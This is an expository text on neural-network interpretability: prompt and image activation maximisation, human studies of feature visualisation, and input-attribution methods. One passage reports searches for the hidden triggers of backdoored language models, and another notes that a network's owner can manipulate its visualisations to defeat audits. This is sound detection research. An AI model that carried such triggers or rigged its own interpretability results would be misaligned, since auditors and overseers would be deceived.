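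| Top training examples | 99 | 0.85 | – | 4.1% |

The averages are rough. One training example scored 35.38 on a scale where the highest training score should be 1, so some of the recorded maxima must have been too low. The comparisons between methods are more reliable because, for each feature, every method's score is divided by the same number. Searches that use gradients did clearly better than those that don't, and the two variants beat plain EPO by a smaller margin.

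In some cases the search also corrected a description. One feature's top examples suggested that it responds to current celebrities, but EPO's prompts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature's description was misleading, and EPO's prompts showed that the feature mostly responds to the number "1".

In one story task, a hiker checks the weather, packs extra water and reaches the summit, and the model predicts that he will be "triumphant". The task is to rewrite the sentence about his preparations so that "injured" becomes more likely. EPO produced "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." GPT-4o did better than EPO on 87.5% of stories and better than EPO-Assist on 83.3%, but GPT-4o was given the target word, whereas the copy of it that assisted EPO was not.

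Searches also exploit loopholes in the objective. In one story, "rash" was meant to describe a politician's healthcare plan as hasty. EPO inserted a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which made the medical sense of "rash" more likely. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO put the target word itself into the sentence 8 times, and EPO-Assist did so twice. A filter can reject such sentences, and Thompson and colleagues had already used one in their tests, but its designers have to anticipate the loophole.

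The hidden-trigger tasks were the hardest. Graham and colleagues used models that they or other researchers had trained to behave abnormally when the prompt contained a certain phrase or kind of context. The search is given the abnormal behaviour and has to find the trigger. When the trigger was a single token, EPO found it in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%. Neither found any trigger of two or three tokens.

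If part of a phrase has no effect on the output, the search cannot build the phrase up gradually and must find the whole of it by chance. The difficulty is similar to that of $h_3$ at (0.5, 0.5). Sometimes the search produced the behaviour in another way, for instance by adding a different question that confused the model.

Choosing a better target can improve the search. For a model whose trigger was a broad type of context, EPO failed when it maximised the output. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to recognise the trigger from recorded activations and used the probe's direction as the target, which produced the behaviour in nearly 100% of cases. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, so this doesn't solve the problem of finding an unknown one. But it shows that the search can work well if researchers can use recordings to identify the right unit to maximise.

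Work on search methods continues. *ADAPT* (2026), for example, proposes a hybrid method for finding prompts that activate sparse autoencoder features in Gemma models.

### The cost of a search

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* states that activation maximisation needs less computation than searching a dataset, but this depends on the number of units studied. One recording of the model's responses to a dataset covers every unit, while activation maximisation is run separately for each. Xiao and Kreiman used 10,000 pictures per unit, and ImageNet has 143 times as many photographs, so at 143 units both methods need about the same number of pictures.

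The calculation is similar for text. One EPO run tests 256 prompts of 12 tokens in each of 300 rounds, or about 920,000 tokens. The dataset search for the "example" neuron covered 500 million tokens, as many as about 540 EPO runs, not counting the gradients EPO computes. Thompson and colleagues report that a run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, so 60 runs on one neuron take more than three hours. At that speed, one run for each of 131,000 autoencoder features would take about 300 days.

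Recording is the practical choice for describing every unit in a model. A search makes more sense for a few particularly important units, or for those that stay inactive on all the recorded text.

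## Do synthetic inputs explain how a model handles ordinary ones?

A search can find an input that strongly activates a unit, but analysts usually want to know what the unit does with ordinary photographs or text. In 2017 Olah and co-workers argued that searching helps with this because it "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". For instance, if a unit's top-activating examples all show dog faces, but the search produces a synthetic picture full of eyes without faces, that suggests the unit detects only the eyes.

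This argument assumes that people can interpret the pictures correctly, and that the network processes synthetic pictures much as it processes photographs. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found mostly evidence against them.

### Predicting which photograph excites a channel

If a synthetic picture explains a channel, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which photographs will activate that channel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants in the main version of the task saw nine reference pictures that strongly activated a channel of the image classifier Inception V1, and nine with the lowest activations. They also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly,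 so guessing would be right half the time. The reference pictures were either synthetic, made with the 2017 method, or photographs from the ImageNet dataset.

In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs and 82 ± 4% with synthetic pictures (the margins are two standard errors). Without any reference pictures, they were close to chance. Synthetic pictures therefore helped people understand the channels, but photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, helped more. When participants answered correctly, they were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs, and more confident.

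The second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and kind of reference pictures. With a single strongly activating picture, the scores were 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic pictures. With the full set of eighteen, the score for photographs was 91%, nearly the same as in the first experiment, and the score for synthetic pictures was 72%, 10 points lower than in the first.

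Experts did no better than lay people. Researchers often publish visualisations of units they picked for being easy to interpret, so Borowski and colleagues also compared hand-picked channels with random ones. The difference was small and not statistically significant, and photographs were still more helpful than synthetic images for the hand-picked channels.

Borowski and colleagues answer the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage in a test about photographs by arguing that an explanation is meant to account for a network's behaviour on natural inputs. This seems right. But the test does little to show whether participants can separate causes from correlations, because a participant who wrongly thinks that a channel detects dog faces, when it detects only eyes, will still pick the photograph of a dog.

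### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a second task to test this. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a plain colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If a channel detects eyes, for example, a participant who knows this should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

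The study recruited 323 people online, and the two first authors also did the task as experts. Each online participant saw only one kind of reference picture:

| Reference pictures | Online participants | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic pictures | 67% | 68% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
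| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic pictures. All four kinds of reference picture helped a little, and none was significantly better than the others for the online participants. If synthetic pictures isolate causes, they should have done best on this task.

Participants with reference pictures did only about 4 percentage points better than simple rules that use no reference pictures. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time, and so would always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch, such as a piece of blue sky.

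Human prediction is an imperfect measure of what a picture explains. People bring their own assumptions about what matters in a photograph, which is why they can score 60% without any information about the channel. A low score can mean that the picture contains no useful information or that people can't extract it, and a high score may only mean that the question was easy. Borowski and colleagues chose photographs from the two extremes of each channel's range, so their 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. In the second task, a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part of the picture that matters, and people tended to score higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

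Both studies also tested only one search method on one network. In a similar task, MACO pictures helped people more than pictures from the 2017 method did, so the negative result does not apply to activation maximisation in general.

Such studies are expensive to repeat for every unit and network. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the group that ran the studies has since built a tool that automatically estimates how well people will understand a unit from its reference pictures. The group also found that individual units in larger vision models trained on more data are not easier to understand, and may be harder.

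### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) directly measured whether a network processes synthetic pictures like photographs, which is a separate question from whether people can use the pictures. They studied the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for one class, such as "cat". If a synthetic cat picture shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

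Their check compares two pictures at one layer at a time. It ranks the layer's activations for each picture and calculates the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Even unrelated photographs have something in common, so the result has to be scaled:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}.$$

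Here $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{different}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{synthetic}}$ the average between a class's synthetic pictures and its photographs. Suppose two cat photographs correlate at 0.40, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.30, and a cat photograph and a synthetic cat at 0.31. Then $s$ is 0.1, and the synthetic cat correlates with cat photographs only barely more than an aeroplane photograph does.

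Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on ten random classes, using ten synthetic pictures for each. (They calculated that comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take about 1,800 years.) Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, $s$ stayed near zero, meaning that the network processed a class's synthetic pictures about as differently from photographs of that class as it did photographs of other classes. Only in the last third did $s$ increase. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result.

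A low score in the first few layers might be harmless. These layers detect edges and textures, and a synthetic picture could have unusual textures but still contain recognisable paws and ears. However, scores were also low in middle layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects.

An ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but slightly different pictures, on which classifiers are 10–15% less accurate. NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same kind of object were processed much more similarly than a synthetic picture and a photograph were, except in the last few layers. But the synthetic pictures may simply be much further from the training data than NINCO is, which seems likely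 because a simple classifier can tell them from photographs more than 99% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This is somewhat stronger than the correlations support, because the check covers every unit in a layer, including those with no influence on the "cat" unit. A synthetic picture, with its patterns repeated from edge to edge, could change thousands of irrelevant activations and still excite the "cat" unit through the same few ear and paw detectors as a photograph. To rule this out, researchers would have to switch off those detectors and see whether both kinds of picture stop exciting the "cat" unit. Still, anyone who claims that a synthetic picture shows how the model normally reaches "cat" now needs evidence.

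Passing the check wouldn't prove that a picture is a good explanation either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass, in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic synthetic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations almost at will while barely changing its behaviour on natural images. For this reason, they advise against using visualisations to audit a model that somebody else trained.

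### What a function's highest point reveals

Visualisations have a more basic limitation that better pictures would not remove, and Geirhos and colleagues express it as a theorem. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an input, with every number scaled between 0 and 1, and returns an activation. A perfect visualisation provides the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. From these, a reader tries to predict the activation on every other input.

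The reader can always guess the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that no reader can guarantee anything better. Whatever rule the reader uses to turn a visualisation into a prediction $g$, and whatever the unit, there is another function $f'$ with exactly the same visualisation for which

$$\max_x \left|f'(x) - g(x)\right| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

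This holds for functions in general and for neural networks, including those that fit their training data as well as possible. It also holds for simpler classes, such as piecewise linear functions and monotonic functions.

Two tiny networks with a single input are enough to show why:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x).$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
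|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first function stays at 0 until the middle and then rises to 1, while the second rises to 1 by the middle and stays there. A visualisation can show the same lowest value of 0 at $x = 0$ and the same highest value of 1 at $x = 1$ for both. But at $x = 0.5$ the first function is 0 and the second is 1. A reader who guesses 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 in both cases, and any other guess is further off for one of them. The reader also can't tell whether the activation at 0.5 is nearer to the highest or the lowest value, which is a second theorem in the paper.

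The argument doesn't depend on the flat stretches, which give $f_1$ many lowest points and $f_2$ many highest ones. If these stretches sloped slightly, so that the values at 0.5 were 0.01 and 0.99, each function would have a single highest and a single lowest point, and the reader's error could still be 0.49.

Knowing a limit on how fast the function changes can help a great deal. Suppose the reader knows that $f$ never changes by more than 1.2 times the change in $x$. Since $f$ is 0 at $x = 0$, it can be at most 0.6 at the middle, and it must be at least 0.4 there to reach 1 at the end. A guess of 0.5 for the middle is then wrong by at most 0.1. If the limit is 1, only a straight line fits, so the reader can predict every value exactly. Networks can change much faster than this, however, and with a limit of 2 or more the reader is no better off than before.

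Knowing that a function is convex also helps, but less. A convex function's graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. This rules out $f_2$ but not the straight line $f(x) = x$, which differs from $f_1$ by 0.5 in the middle. The largest possible error falls from half the range to a quarter.

Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception V1, they started searches from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned in the first steps. Units whose gradients turned less tended to be easier for people to interpret (correlation −0.36). But a second measure, how far the whole search departed from a straight line, had no clear relation to interpretability. They call the evidence preliminary.

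The theorem concerns the worst case, so a reader can still be right about most inputs and about most of the units that training produces. It therefore doesn't contradict the 82% in the first experiment. For every unit that a participant reads correctly, there is a possible unit with the same pictures that the participant would read wrongly, but training may rarely produce such units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often networks learn them.

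The formal result also assumes a single highest point and a single lowest one. Several pictures provide more information, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that two simple functions can share five or ten peaks and still differ greatly near them. A unit's top-activating examples have the same limitation, even though they are natural inputs and would pass the similarity check. Inputs with middling activations are more useful. For example, a single recording at $x = 0.5$ would distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$. This is a good reason to describe a unit using examples from across its whole activation range.

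How strongly a unit can respond may also be a poor guide to when it usually responds. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* studied a diffusion model, which builds up a picture over many time steps, and compared how often a feature was active at each step with how far a search could raise its activation. For one of four features examined closely, the strongest visualisation came from time steps when the feature was less often active.

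### Suggesting a hypothesis or confirming it

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploratory use, where a synthetic input suggests what a unit might do and the analyst then tests the idea by other means. They do not recommend it for confirmatory use, where the synthetic input is the evidence that the idea is right.

The strange prompts that excited the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B are useful because they suggest that the neuron responds to "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple". An analyst can check this by recording the neuron on ordinary text that contains those words. If the neuron responds, it no longer matters how the network processed the strange prompts. If it doesn't, the analyst has lost only the effort of a search. By contrast, a synthetic picture of a dog's eye that excites a channel doesn't confirm that the channel detects eyes, because the channel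 may respond to something else in photographs.

They also recommend always combining visualisations with other methods, including dataset examples, as Olah and colleagues had done. This is sensible, but showing people both kinds of picture at once is not enough. In the task with covered photographs, people scored no higher with the mixed set than with either kind alone. People can see the same wrong pattern in both. The combination is more useful if the analyst forms an idea from one source and tests it on the other. Agreement between the two still isn't proof, because other researchers have shown that someone who controls the network can also change which photographs activate a unit most.

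### Keeping synthetic inputs close to natural ones

Another response is to make the synthetic inputs more ordinary, as the fluency penalty in Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation does for text. But the penalty measures only how probable the words are, and an input that looks ordinary can still affect a network in unusual ways.

Some evidence comes from a network trained to recognise scenes, which Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) studied in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* For each photograph, they had diffusion models generate realistic pictures of the same kind of scene with the same objects. One version used only a text prompt listing the objects, and the other also started from the photograph and altered it slightly. They then compared activations in a late layer of 64 neurons.

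For neurons whose labelled concept matched an object in the photograph, the photograph produced the higher activation in 65.7% of comparisons with the first version and 74.0% with the second. If the network responded to both kinds of picture alike, these figures should be near 50%. The figure was above 92% when the researchers selected neurons that the photograph had strongly activated, but this is much less informative because almost any other picture would activate those neurons less. A generated picture may also lack some of the listed objects, which could account for part of the difference, especially when the generator had only a text prompt. The effect is therefore probably real but moderate, and the generated pictures looked far more like photographs than the products of activation maximisation do.

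*Feature accentuation* constrains the network's activations instead of the picture's appearance. As *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes it, the search starts from a photograph $x_0$ and maximises

$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda \left\lVert f_l(\tau(x)) - f_l(\tau(x_0)) \right\rVert,$$

where $f_l$ gives the activations at an early layer $l$, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, applied in the same way to both pictures. The penalty grows as the new picture's activations move away from those of the photograph. With too small a $\lambda$, the picture fills with unnatural patterns, and with too large a one it hardly changes. At suitable values, the search exaggerates details that are already there.

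Its developers ran the similarity check on the method, using an ordinary correlation of activations. Accentuated pictures of a class followed a path through the network similar to that of photographs of the class. On average, they were closer to the photographs than the photographs were to one another. With $\lambda$ at zero, the pictures drifted towards the path of conventional visualisations. The match with photographs is much better than the 2017 method achieved, but it is partly built in, since the search starts from a photograph and penalises moving away from that photograph's activations.

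Accentuation can also show what a unit responds to in one particular photograph, but the result can mislead. When the developers accentuated "school bus" in a picture of an iguana, parts of the animal came to look like a bus, although the network had found nothing like a bus in the original. They therefore hide the changes wherever an attribution method gives the original photograph a low score for that unit, so the result also depends on the attribution method.

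*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for a picture whose activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, such as 50 random pictures of a class, instead of maximising the activation. For each channel, the method sorts the activations from all positions in the new picture, sorts and averages those from the photographs, and reduces the squared differences between the two lists. If a channel has the values 5, 0 and 1 in the new picture and 2, 3 and 0 in the reference, the sorted lists are (0, 1, 5) and (0, 2, 3), and the mean squared difference is about 1.67. Twenty dog eyes in one picture would give an eye channel too many high values, so the search avoids such repetition.

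The classifier ResNet50 assigned the right class to 99.9% of the VITAL pictures made for it, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the 2017 method. CLIP, a separate model, recognised 66.6% of the VITAL pictures and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL pictures also scored highest, both when participants rated how well a picture matched a word or a set of photographs and when they named what it showed.

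However, this removes much of the reason for making a synthetic picture. The reference photographs for a hidden unit are patches that strongly activate it, so a VITAL picture in effect summarises recorded examples, and can include things that often appear alongside the feature the unit detects. Görgün and colleagues give the example of grass, which appears in many pictures of birds but is irrelevant to a unit that detects beaks. They reduce the problem by weighting each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit.

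Methods that match internal activations tend to do well on the similarity check because it measures something close to what they optimise. A good score is therefore weaker evidence for them than for a method that never used those activations. The same applies to attribution methods. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests them by comparing activations layer by layer, but constrains some of them to preserve those activations. A more independent test would check whether feature visualisations help people predict the effect of covering part of a photograph.

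## How is a model's sensitivity to its input measured?

The simplest way to find out which parts of an input a network's output depends on is to remove one part, for example by covering part of a photograph, then run the network again and record how much the output changes. Most other attribution methods vary this experiment by removing several parts at once or making the change very small.

Let $f(x)$ be the output on an input $x$ with $n$ parts, such as patches of a picture or words of a text. Image networks need a fixed number of pixels, so the analyst can't leave a part out and instead replaces it with a baseline value, such as grey or zero. For the door-sensor network,

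$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5).$$

We will explain the output of $f$ on (1, 1), using (0, 0) as the baseline. The function's values are $f(1, 1) = 2$, $f(0, 0) = 0$, $f(1, 0) = 7$ and $f(0, 1) = 0$.

### Removing one part at a time

Occlusion gives part $i$ the score

$$o_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the input with only part $i$ at its baseline value. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. On a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability of the right label dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the face was covered but a ball was still visible, the network answered "tennis ball".

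Occlusion needs one run for the original and one for each part. A square that moves in steps of 16 pixels across a picture of 224 by 224 has 196 positions, so the map takes 197 runs. For the door sensors, three runs are enough:

$$o_1 = f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 2 - 0 = 2, \qquad o_2 = f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 2 - 7 = -5.$$

Occlusion scores each part of the input by removing it while everything else stays in place, so it can miss parts that substitute for each other. If the two sensors gave equal readings and the output were the larger of the two, removing either sensor alone would change nothing, and both scores would be zero.

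### Learning which region to remove

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used gradient descent to choose the region. Their mask $m$ has a value for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it completely with a constant colour, noise or a blurred version of the picture. If $\Phi(x; m)$ is the masked picture, the "deletion game" looks for

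$$m^* = \arg\min_m \left[\lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + f(\Phi(x; m))\right].$$

The first term penalises each removed pixel, and the second rewards masks that lower the score for the label. Together they select a small region whose removal stops the network from recognising the object. In a "preservation game", the goal is instead to find a small region that is enough to keep the score high.

The search for a mask takes about 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Without constraints, it tends to produce masks that exploit quirks of the network, much as activation maximisation does. One mask added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi therefore penalised jagged masks, built them from a coarse grid and shifted them slightly at random. With these constraints, the mask for a Pekinese covered only its face, and the mask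 for a CD player left out the speakers next to it.

In the door-sensor example, with $\lambda$ below 2, the deletion game removes $x_1$ and keeps $x_2$, which lowers the output from 2 to 0. The preservation game keeps $x_1$ and removes $x_2$, which raises the output to 7. Both masks single out the first sensor, but the preservation mask creates an input that the sensors never produce.

The result depends on $\lambda$, which is hard to set. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this by fixing the mask's area, finding the best mask of that size, and then looking for the smallest area that reaches a chosen output. An analyst can save computation by training a second network to predict the mask in a single forward pass, as *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) describes.

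### Fitting a line to many perturbed copies

LIME removes random combinations of parts and summarises the results with a linear formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). For a picture, the parts are patches of similar pixels, and for text they are words. Each perturbed copy has a list $z$ with a 1 for every part that is present and a 0 for every part that is missing. LIME runs the model on every copy $x_z$ and fits

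$$g(z) = \varphi_0 + \sum_i \varphi_i z_i \quad \text{by minimising} \quad \sum_z \pi(z)\left(f(x_z) - g(z)\right)^2.$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is higher for copies closer to the original. The slope $\varphi_i$ is the score for part $i$, and estimates how much that part adds to the output on average among inputs near the original. LIME limits the number of parts with non-zero slopes so that the explanation stays readable.

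The door sensors have only four combinations, so no sampling is needed. Suppose (1, 1) has a weight of 1, each input with one sensor removed has a weight of ½, and (0, 0) has a weight of ¼. The best fit is then

$$g(z) = 2.22 + 3.67 z_1 - 3.33 z_2.$$

The linear formula predicts 2.56 for (1, 1), where the true output is 2, because no such formula fits all four points. The scores also depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If all four inputs count equally, the slopes are 4.5 and −2.5. If the weights fall very steeply, the slopes approach the occlusion scores of 2 and −5.

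Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies per explanation, which took about ten minutes for one prediction by the Inception image classifier. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and it can expose a bad classifier. For example, one model distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. However, LIME can only find effects that appear when parts of the input are removed. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", removing patches one by one won't reveal the reason.

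### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the parts of the input, and the payoff is the change in output from the baseline. The analyst starts from the baseline, adds the parts one at a time in some order, and records how much each one changes the output. A part's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output over all possible orders.

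Two sensors have two orders:

| Order | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 7$ | $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = -5$ |
| $x_2$ first | $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 2$ | $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0$ |
| Average | 4.5 | −2.5 |

In general, if $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present, the Shapley value is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

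The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The values always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 here.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that, among scores that add up in this way, only Shapley values also have two other properties: a missing part gets a score of zero, and a part's score never falls if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Standard LIME can violate these requirements, as the prediction of 2.56 illustrates.

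Calculating Shapley values exactly takes one run for every subset of the input's parts. That is $2^n$ runs for $n$ parts, or more than a million for 20 parts, so analysts usually estimate the values by sampling random orders of the parts. Lundberg and Lee found weights $\pi(z)$ for which LIME's regression gives exactly the Shapley values. This version, called Kernel SHAP, needs fewer runs than sampling orders does for similar accuracy.

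The method also needs a definition of the model's output when part of the input is missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over inputs that share the known parts, but they usually approximate this by treating the parts as independent. For the door sensors, using the exact definition changes the result. With neither reading known, the average output on the natural data is 1. Once either reading is known to be 1, the other must be 1 too, so the output is 2. Each sensor therefore gets a score of 0.5. This version never uses the input (1, 0), but it gives half the credit to a sensor that has no effect on the output in the natural data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that how a method represents missing parts is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

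### Using gradients

The gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass, however many parts there are. Close to $x$, it gives the approximation

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i.$$

At (1, 1), where $h_3$ is inactive, only the term $2x_1$ matters, and the gradient is (2, 0).

Fong and Vedaldi object to using gradients to measure what matters in a particular picture. For a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is $w$ for every picture, including a blank one. A common alternative multiplies each derivative by its input value, which gives $w_i x_i$. For the sensors at (1, 1), the result is still (2, 0).

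Gradients also miss effects that have levelled off. The earlier function $f_2(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x)$, for example, is flat from the middle onwards, so its gradient at $x = 1$ is zero. Integrated gradients, introduced in 2017, average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right) d\alpha.$$

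For $f_2$, the slope is 2 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 1, which accounts for the whole rise. Integrated gradients, like Shapley values, add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

For the sensors, both readings are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The unit $h_3$ is inactive along the whole line, so the gradient is always (2, 0). Multiplying by the distance, which is 1 for each sensor, gives scores of 2 and 0. In practice, the analyst replaces the integral with a sum over a few points. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses 20 points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass.

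A path other than the straight line can give different scores. If the path raised $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$, the scores would be 7 and −5. If it raised $x_2$ first, they would be 2 and 0. Averaging the scores from these two paths gives the Shapley values.

### Averaging the response to noise

Neuroscientists often show an animal random patterns and average the ones that came just before a cell fired. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied this to artificial networks. For random inputs $x_k$ and responses $y_k$, the average is

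$$\mu = \frac{\sum_k y_k x_k}{\sum_k y_k}.$$

Inputs that produce a strong response get more weight in $\mu$, so $\mu$ differs from the plain average wherever the input affects the response. The method doesn't need gradients or photographs.

Suppose both door sensors report independent random values between 0 and 1. The average input is (0.5, 0.5), but the average weighted by the output is about (0.70, 0.44), so high values of $x_1$ and low values of $x_2$ go with high outputs. A closely related method, a linear fit to the same data, gives slopes of 2.94 for $x_1$ and −0.94 for $x_2$. These slopes describe the network's average behaviour over the random inputs, not its behaviour at (1, 1).

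Borji and Lin fed one million noise images to a network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and averaged the images that it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like those digits. To test how much information the averages contained, the researchers labelled each real digit by the average it matched best. These labels were right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they repeated the test with logistic regression, a simpler classifier, the averages didn't look like digits but 47.6% of the labels were right, so an average's resemblance to a digit is a poor guide to how much information it contains.

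The method works less well on larger images, because random pixels almost never resemble an object. Borji and Lin tested a network with 1,000 labels on a million images that had somewhat more structure than plain noise, and the network never gave 564 of the labels. The images were smaller than those the network had trained on, which may have increased the number of missing labels.

### Why the scores differ

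The table gives all the scores for the door sensors at (1, 1), with the baseline at (0, 0) where the method uses one:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model runs for $n$ parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | −5 | $n + 1$ |
| LIME, with the weights above | 3.67 | −3.33 | often thousands |
| Shapley values | 4.5 | −2.5 | $2^n$ if exact |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 1, with a backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | about 20, with backward passes |
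| Noise, straight-line fit | 2.94 | −0.94 | thousands to millions |

The disagreement comes entirely from $h_3$. Removing $x_2$ alone creates the input (1, 0), which activates $h_3$ and raises the output to 7. Occlusion compares (1, 1) directly with this input. Shapley values use it in one of the two orders, so $x_2$ gets half of the −5. The gradient and integrated gradients only use inputs on which $h_3$ is inactive. Without $h_3$, the function would be linear on these inputs, and all six methods would give 2 and 0.

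Occlusion, Shapley values, the gradient and integrated gradients are all correct here, but they measure different things. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails and reports 0 needs the occlusion score, because the output would jump by 5. Someone who wants to know how the output depends on the sensors while they work normally should use the integrated gradients. The Shapley values divide the total change of 2 between the sensors according to a particular definition of fairness, but neither 4.5 nor −2.5 is the effect of any single change to the input.

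Real networks have many units like $h_3$. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Removing words and passages

With language models, the output is usually a long piece of text rather than a single number, so analysts often measure the log-probability of the response the model has already given. If $p(r \mid c)$ is the probability of the response $r$ given the prompt $c$, the score of passage $i$ is

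$$\ln p(r \mid c) - \ln p(r \mid c_{-i}).$$

If removing a passage lowers the response's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the passage scores about 2.3.

When the probabilities aren't available, the analyst can sample several answers and count how many change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to work out how many hours two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle. All five sampled answers were 1, which is correct. When the researchers removed the request for an answer in hours, the model usually answered 60, the time in minutes. When they removed the number of pieces and the people's speeds, it guessed a small number of hours.

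Removing each token of a 10,000-token prompt separately takes 10,000 runs. A coarse-to-fine search needs far fewer. For a prompt with ten paragraphs of ten sentences, the analyst can remove each paragraph in turn, and then each sentence in the highest-scoring paragraph. This takes 20 runs besides the original, instead of 100. But the search may miss a paragraph whose sentences have opposite effects, or a fact that appears in two paragraphs. AttriBoT (2024) combines this kind of search with reusing computations for unchanged text and estimating some scores with a smaller model. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) instead uses a fixed number of runs and chooses which passages to test next based on earlier results.

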